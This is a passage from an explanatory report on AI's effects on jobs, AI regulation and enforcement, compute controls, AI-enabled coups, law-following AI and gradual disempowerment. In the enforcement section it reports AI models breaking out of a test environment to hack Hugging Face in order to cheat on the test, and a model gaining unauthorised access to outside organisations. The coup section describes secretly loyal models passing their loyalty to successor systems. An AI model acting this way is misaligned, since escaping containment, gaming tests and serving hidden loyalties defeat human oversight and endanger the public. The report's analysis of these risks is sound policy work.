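| Junior hiring at similar firms that use AI more or less | It falls further at heavy users | It falls about equally |
| The gap for young workers as overall hiring recovers | It persists or widens | It narrows |
| Older workers in exposed occupations | They fall behind as AI improves | The gap stays among newcomers |
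| Output at firms that hire fewer juniors | It holds up | It falls along with staff |

Comparing firms would be most informative, but the ADP records do not identify firms, so researchers cannot link them to data on AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with high AI use may also have more technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

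*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) describes mounting evidence that the American labour market's recovery was regaining momentum. If hiring picks up in general and young people in occupations exposed to AI still fall further behind, the business cycle becomes a much weaker explanation for their difficulties.

The gap may be spreading to older workers, though the signs are faint. In a larger sample of firms with records since 2021, employment of people aged 26 to 30 grew about 7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance. A clear gap among people in their thirties would be much stronger evidence, since it would suggest AI was beginning to replace experience as well as formal knowledge.

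The most revealing evidence about human-level AI would come from the work that people still do. Danish workers have taken on new tasks such as checking AI's output and fitting AI tools into their firm's routines. If people are still doing these tasks in several years, human labour remains a bottleneck. If firms instead automate each new task soon after it appears, new work is no longer replacing the work that AI takes over. Another warning would be a sudden fall in pay among experienced workers whose pay had been rising, because it could mean that AI had become able to do the last tasks that required people.

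Few governments could detect AI's effects on jobs in time. Lee notes that official surveys have falling response rates, collect little information about tasks and appear after long delays. Denmark is better prepared, because its tax authorities record the pay, hours and occupation of every employee each month. Even there, Humlum and Vestergaard had to run their own survey to find out who was using AI.

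## Enforcing rules on AI, and using AI to enforce rules

A government that struggles to track how AI is changing jobs may also struggle to tell whether AI companies obey the law. To enforce a rule on advanced AI, officials need a clear definition of who must follow it, information about what those companies are doing, and staff who can understand it. They also need penalties that matter to very large firms and a way to enforce the rule against firms in other countries. The European Union has gone further towards this than the United States or Britain, but it has had its main powers for only four months.

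### The laws so far

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* gives 7%, which is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright.

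California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities but has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

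| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | November 2023 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California | Nobody; companies volunteer |
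| Power to demand access to a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | None |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

### Defining what companies must do

The European and American laws assign the strictest duties partly by the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. Officials can use this count before anyone knows what the model can do.

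Defining what counts as obeying is harder. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of these choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without requiring every company to make the same ones.

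SB 53 has the same weakness, because each developer writes the plan that the state then holds it to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its plan required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To settle the dispute, a court would have to decide what OpenAI meant in its plan, and a company can write a vaguer plan to avoid such disputes.

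It is also unclear how far the European rules apply to models that a company has not released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model separately gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission was investigating both companies.

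*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption exempts such testing, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Act covers a model's whole life. The dispute matters for human-level AI because a company might use it for months to speed up its own research before selling it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could be powerless during the most dangerous period. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

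### What officials have found out

So far, the AI Office has enforced the rules mainly by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen later confirmed that Chinese companies had also received requests.

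OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The clearest advantage of legal powers over goodwill is that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

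Britain's institute can test models only if developers agree. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the institute had tested over 30 models by April. But Computer Weekly described MPs' concern in 2024 that some developers had reportedly broken promises to let it test models before release. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair asked ministers after the Hugging Face attack whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In November, another committee (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release.

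The advantage of a voluntary system is that an engineer may speak more freely to a researcher who cannot fine the company than to a regulator who can. Legislators could keep some of this benefit by giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator. But a company has the most reason to stop cooperating when it has something serious to hide, and under a voluntary system the institute can do nothing about it.

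### Too few experts, and fines of very different sizes

The EU's AI Office is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across the units handling compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, though most of them would arrive too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

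Money is only part of the hiring problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found important jobs unfilled, including that of lead scientific adviser, which the office has since filled. Britain's institute has recruited leading researchers while paying less than companies do, which suggests that interesting work and early access to models can partly make up for lower pay.

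National governments are further behind. They are responsible for much of the enforcement of the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

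The EU delayed duties that mostly concern present harms but went ahead with its rules for the most advanced models. The proposal for the delay linked it to technical standards that were not ready, and rules covering thousands of employers and banks need far more preparation than rules for a few dozen developers. These practical reasons could explain the difference, though campaigners such as Loi and colleagues might see it as proof that governments care more about future AI.

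For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in September 2026, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue, while California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be about eight minutes' revenue. A company might commit several violations at once, and it would also want to avoid bad publicity, but the Californian fine alone is too small to influence a decision about a major release.

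### Reaching companies abroad

The EU can fine an American or Chinese company because the company wants to sell to Europeans. Such fines work well for ordinary products, but a company can respond by keeping a model out of Europe, and the Commission cannot easily stop it from using the model at home. Britain's position is weaker because its market is smaller. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach.

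Rules are even harder to enforce on open models, because nobody can recall them after release. A regulator could only fine the developer, and that may not work if the developer has no office, customers or money in Europe. International rules would help, and Virkkunen wants them, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes American opposition.

### Why governments look to computing hardware

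Computing hardware may be easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large data centres are hard to hide. Chips are easier to withhold than algorithms or datasets, which people can copy endlessly. Officials can count chips and measure what they can do. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

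A developer would need roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With cooling, the chips would use around 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes.

This kind of control weakens as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years at that rate, about 450 of the same chips could do the work of 29,000. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on training do little about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Controlling hardware can delay the spread of an ability, perhaps by years, but probably cannot prevent it.

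Enforcement has been difficult even while the supply is concentrated. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of the size described above. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of the chip models in the case, the H200, to approved customers in China.

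Officials who count chips also learn little about how people use them, because the same data centre can train a weather model or a hacking tool. To learn more, a government might require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, or require chips to report their location. Sastry and colleagues warn that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. They suggest limiting controls to the largest amounts of computing power, which would not affect most researchers and businesses.

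### What happens when AI catches almost everyone

AI can also make governments much better at enforcing ordinary laws. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968):

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

Suppose the fine for speeding is $200. If police catch 1% of offences, each offence costs the driver $2 on average. If AI cameras catch 90%, the average cost rises to $180, making the law 90 times as harsh without any change to the statute. A driver who kept speeding slightly 200 times a year would pay $36,000 instead of $400. To keep the average penalty at $2, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about $2.22.

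Most drivers would slow down, which may be what the legislature wanted. People respond differently to a 1% chance of losing $200 and a certain loss of $2, although Becker's formula treats them as equivalent. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews evidence that a greater chance of getting caught deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. A small fine that speeding drivers almost always get might therefore reduce speeding more than a large one they rarely get.

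Legislators might not reduce fines when detection improves. The Australian state of Queensland raised its fine for using a phone while driving to A$1,000 in February 2020, when a police officer usually had to see the offence. It began using AI cameras to help fine drivers in November 2021, and the fine has since gone up. A 2025 report by the Queensland Audit Office found that the cameras, which also check seat belts, made about 208 million assessments in 2024, more than any police force could have made, and led to about 114,000 fines. Many voters will be happy with this because using a phone at the wheel can kill people, but the same technology could enforce rules that hardly anyone wants applied every time.

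Better detection would not fix California's AI law, however, because even a certain fine of $1 million is trivial for the largest developers.

### What people could gain

Automated enforcement could make the law more consistent. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of success before one judge and 5% before another in the same building. An AI system that applied one standard to everyone could remove much of this luck. Auditors could test it with thousands of invented cases to see whether it treated similar people alike.

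Obeying the law could also become cheaper. A small restaurant might ask an AI system whether its kitchen plans meet fire regulations instead of paying a consultant. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests that some rules for AI companies should take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. This would partly address the complaint that regulation burdens small firms, although companies would have reason to want their compliance software to be lenient.

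Regulators could also use AI to make up for their lack of staff. A team of 40 could have AI read every safety report from 30 companies and pick out claims the evidence doesn't support. But the companies the team supervises probably make the best systems for this, so officials would need to check the results with a competitor's model or one of their own.

### Losing discretion

Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine how advanced AI could change government in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. (This is not the Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.) They start from the idea that freedom depends on a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. AI could upset this balance by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control. It could also leave a government too weak to enforce its laws if companies and private groups adopt AI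 much faster than the state does. Refusing to use AI in government is therefore not automatically the safe choice.

Much of their argument is about discretion. A police officer can decide not to fine a driver who is rushing a child to hospital. As software takes over such decisions, power moves from the officer to the people who design the system. This can be an improvement if the officer was biased, but a designer's bad decision affects everyone the system is used on, not just the few people one officer deals with.

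Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple data-matching rather than advanced AI to identify welfare debts. Officials took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from the income they had reported to the welfare agency as evidence of a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In September 2025 it agreed to pay them a further A$475 million in compensation.

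Britain's tax authority made a similar mistake in 2025, when it suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete, and many of the families had come home from a holiday. A more intelligent system might have noticed that the children were still attending school. Human-level AI could probably exercise discretion better than these systems did, and perhaps better than a tired official. That would address the complaint that software is too rigid, but people affected by its decisions would still need someone with the power to overrule it.

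Justin Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people meaningfully involved in decisions, but this is easy to do badly. For example, an official who must review 500 automated decisions a day has about a minute for each and will probably approve almost all of them.

Very effective enforcement might also make bad laws harder to change. In many countries, gay men broke laws against gay sex for decades before legislators repealed them, and their lives helped to persuade other people that the laws were wrong. If the police had caught nearly all of them, far fewer people might have been left to make the case. But voters may tolerate a bad law because the police seldom enforce it, and enforcing it against everyone could lead to its repeal, though that is much more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

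### How governments used AI in 2025 and 2026

Iran has used AI to enforce a law that many people reject. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described how the authorities used drones, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to make women cover their hair. Police and approved members of the public could report a car in which a woman was breaking the rule. The owner then received a text message warning that the authorities could impound the car.

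American officials have used AI mainly in immigration. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that the department could cancel their visas. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI uses, published in January 2026, included Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers identify people by photographing their faces.

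London's Metropolitan Police reported that its facial recognition cameras were much more accurate than critics had feared. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in public places and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which 10 were false. The alerts led to 962 arrests. In January 2026, the government announced that police in England and Wales would get 50 facial recognition vans instead of 10. At the same error rate, a national network that scanned 50 million faces a day would produce about 160 false alerts daily. A longer list of wanted people could produce many more, because each face would have more chances to match the wrong person.

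Accuracy alone does not settle whether police should use such a system, because a perfectly accurate one would also be better at identifying everybody at a protest. The EU has set some limits in advance. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement. But police may still use real-time identification for some purposes, such as looking for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack, so a government could legally build the whole network and later change the rules for using it.

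### Rulers who no longer need people

Even the harshest rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, because a small group with enough capable AI might not need soldiers or officials to cooperate.

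They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass on its loyalty to the successors it helped build, until the army was using models with the same loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to outmanoeuvre anyone who might stop them.

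To counter these dangers, they recommend that companies and governments agree that AI must not help anyone stage a coup, and that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. They say an army should use systems from several developers, so that one compromised model could not control every weapon. They also say legislators and courts should have access to AI as capable as the president's.

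No government has yet fallen this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about systems that mostly do not exist. Armies also buy equipment slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to be especially careful with anything that might turn on them. But commanders may accept greater risks if a rival is automating its forces. A would-be dictator's opponents would have AI too, which should help them as long as neither side gets far ahead. But if AI research accelerates as sharply as some forecasters expect, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

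Human soldiers do not always refuse orders to fire on civilians. In June 1989 Chinese troops obeyed orders and killed large numbers of people around Tiananmen Square. An AI system that reliably refused to fire on peaceful protesters would be a better safeguard than many human armies.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, arguing that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should serve their users only within the law. An agent would refuse to fake evidence for a prosecutor, just as an honest police officer should. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a ban on "unreasonable" searches. Current models can read the law in ordinary language and reason about how it applies.

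The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. Companies already have legal duties without being human, but fear of punishment restrains the people who run them. An AI agent may not fear prison or a fine, so its developer has to build in obedience to the law before anyone uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could make this a condition of deployment.

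But lawyers often disagree about what is legal. Suppose a president orders troops into a city and no court has yet ruled on whether this is legal. If the army's AI refuses whenever there is doubt, the president may be unable to respond to a real emergency. If it obeys whenever someone can offer a plausible legal argument, the president could get an illegal order carried out with the help of one loyal lawyer. The AI could instead ask a court for a quick ruling, if the courts were still independent and fast enough.

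A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. An AI system that followed every statute might have enforced the laws that followed. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey the core of constitutional law as well, but constitutions vary, and some would not have prevented this.

Governments may not want such systems either. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War threatened to force the company to modify a model, and a government that wanted to break the law could make similar threats in private. A promise that an army's AI obeys the law gives little assurance unless legislators or judges can test the model the army is using.

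For ordinary users, the rules would have to be narrower. A phone agent that refused to help with any illegal act might decline to plan a car journey that broke the speed limit by two miles an hour. This would recreate the problem of the $200 fine, with a refusal in place of a penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of this problem by concentrating on high-stakes uses and the most important laws, but legislators would still have to decide which laws those are.

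## How society might change if human work is no longer needed

AI systems that obeyed every law could still leave people with much less influence over their own societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a coup, a war or any sudden leap in what AI can do. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without their labour, taxes and cooperation.
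2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for most of what people contribute.
3. Firms and countries that keep relying on people fall behind those that do not, so few can refuse to switch.
4. The more they switch, the less they lose by neglecting people.
5. Changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
6. Eventually people no longer have the means to reverse any of this.

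Today, a government that let its schools decay would later collect less tax because its workers would be less skilled. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, bad schools would barely reduce that revenue.

Culture could change for a similar reason. Until now, beliefs that harmed their followers have tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, banned sex and now have only a few members. But if AI systems spread a belief and AI labour supported it, that belief could thrive however much it harmed people.

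The fifth step makes the others harder to resist. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to lobby for laws that make replacement easier. Politicians who depend on its taxes have reason to support them, and voters who get their news and companionship from AI may see nothing wrong.

People could lose their influence and still be numerous and prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain control. For example, a country that needs AI to run its power grid but could vote to change how the AI runs it is dependent on AI but not permanently disempowered.

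David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wilbin in August 2025 that, in his personal judgement, there was a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

People could still have income after losing their wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that they would still own the companies, land and computers, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could take more than half of that income in tax and give the revenue to people. People with money would also still decide which films and news services succeeded.

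On this view, it is more likely that a few people end up with nearly all the power than that everyone loses it. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The essay's guess is that if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

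Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot. They add that people can keep formal power without having real control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what it collects. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because English kings lost power partly through violent conflict, including a civil war in which Parliament fought Charles I and then had him beheaded.

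People who lose their jobs and influence gain little if a few executives keep theirs. But the disagreement over the main danger matters for policy. If it is concentration of power, governments should spread ownership widely and guard against coups. If it is that competition pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI, governments may need to slow the handover, which would be a mistake if well-aligned AI made better decisions than people do.

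*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual change gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. This works only if people notice the change while they still have enough influence to act on it.

### Governments that already need few workers

Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series, compares AI to oil, which provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In 2022, corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI raised that share towards Norwegian or Saudi levels, it would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers.

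*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, each had the same autocratic ruler for decades, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

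Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise because oil-rich rulers pay for hospitals and schools out of fear, when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, as one did in Oman. In their main statistical model, secondary school enrolment 15 years later was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in oil states that had not. Separatist revolts had no comparable effect, probably because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

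The Intelligence Curse accepts this evidence but doubts that it will apply to advanced AI. A ruler with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones might no longer fear a revolt, and could then cut the benefits.

Norway is a more encouraging example, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* notes that this success is usually attributed to the well-developed political institutions Norway had before it exported oil. Other rich democracies would also have working courts and elections before AI replaced their workers. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it does not show how a democracy would behave if it hardly needed its workers.

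Oman is evidence that people don't have to be poor just because the state doesn't need them, but it is much weaker evidence that they will keep any influence. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* describes recent governments of this kind as "responsive but undemocratic".

### Would people resist?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that declines with little opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, and they expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain any revolt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this is unrealistic. Workers have organised in the past. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

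Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union has stronger job protection and social security than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Conflict could start before human-level AI exists, because people act on what they expect. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

The possibility that people will resist is a good objection to any single forecast, but resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike of almost five months. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If automation will take away workers' bargaining power, they should make their demands while employers still depend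 on them.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of wages lagging behind economic growth. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes figures from the economic historian Robert Allen showing that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. If pay had kept up with output, it would have been about 30% higher by 1840. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) finds that the profit rate doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century. After mid-century, wages grew in line with productivity.

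In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) disputes the explanation. He agrees that workers' living standards lagged behind output, but finds that their share of national income changed little. Wages kept pace with productivity when he measured them against the prices of what workers made. A spinner's pay might have bought much more cotton cloth than before but hardly any more bread. If Crafts is right, this period is a poor example of machines shifting income from workers to owners.

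Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers gained at first because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper. The MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts that their pay and conditions collapsed when the power loom took over weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, conclude that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share of the gains. British workers had little power to do so, since Parliament banned trade unions until 1824 and few workers could vote.

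What happened to the weavers could easily happen again in a profession that AI first helps and then replaces. The later recovery depended on factories, railways and offices that needed more and more people, so it is less likely to happen again if AI reaches human level.

### An unemployed town

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) is the best-known study of a community without work. It describes Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed around 1930. By the time the research team arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment relief.

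The researchers collected diaries, visited homes and secretly timed people walking down the main street. The unemployed men had more free time but did less with it. They walked slowly, stopped often and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. Political activity also declined. The researchers classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken by despair or apathy.

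Marienthal's families had lost most of their income as well as their work, so the loss of work alone may not explain their decline. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, compared with 19 for the apathetic ones. The benefit rules also discouraged activity, because officials could stop a man's payments if he earned a little from odd jobs. Marienthal is therefore a strong warning about unemployment with meagre benefits, but much weaker evidence about unemployment on a comfortable income.

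### Chinese imports and American politics

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied a more recent shock, the growth of Chinese exports, in *The China Syndrome*. They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007, some of which happened to make goods, such as furniture, that China was starting to export. To separate China's growing strength as an exporter from changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

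For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Government payments replaced only around a tenth of the lost wages. Later research by Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price put the national loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of American employment. But *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that employment in the affected areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off, and that few people had moved away.

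The political effects were mixed. *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), which they wrote with Majlesi, found that affected areas shifted towards Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, majority-white districts became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while majority-non-white districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

Job losses from AI could be worse than those from Chinese imports because they might happen everywhere at once, leaving no booming city to move to. But they could be easier to compensate, since human-level AI would probably add far more to national income than those imports did. The lessons from Chinese imports that apply best to AI are that cheap goods for everyone did not make up for the loss of jobs in particular places, and that people mostly never got the compensation they could have received.

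### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash, run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund. For three years from late 2020, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Before the trial, participants' households earned about $30,000 a year on average.

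Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the others, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. They mostly spent the extra time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), reports that stress fell and access to food improved in the first year, but these gains faded in the second, and physical health did not measurably improve.

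The trial is good evidence that a modest payment neither stops people working nor transforms their lives. It cannot show how people would live on a payment that replaced their jobs, because most participants kept working and knew the money would end after three years.

### Income, status and purpose

These cases changed different things at once, which makes it hard to tell what hurts people when work disappears.

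| Case | Income | Daily work | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Collapsed | Continued, on worse terms | Fell |
| Marienthal | Fell sharply | Disappeared for most families | Fell |
| US areas competing with China | Fell | Disappeared for some | Fell |
| Cash trial | Rose by $1,000 a month | Mostly continued | Probably rose a little |

None of them shows what happens when income holds up and work disappears, which is the situation an optimist expects.

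A smaller experiment better separates the effects of work from those of money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave some paid work, others about the same amount of money without work, and a third group neither. Work improved mental well-being considerably more than money alone. When asked, 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people elsewhere would miss their jobs.

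Much of the harm from unemployment may be a loss of status. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although their days hardly changed. They had moved from a group that is expected to work to one that is not. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Clark found that being out of work hurt British people less where many others were also unemployed. A society in which hardly anyone worked might therefore attach little shame to it. People would still lose the routine and company that a job provides, but clubs, sports and volunteering might replace these.

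People can lose bargaining power without feeling any worse. A comfortable pensioner may be happy for decades and only discover how little influence she has when the government cuts her pension.

### Abundance and leisure

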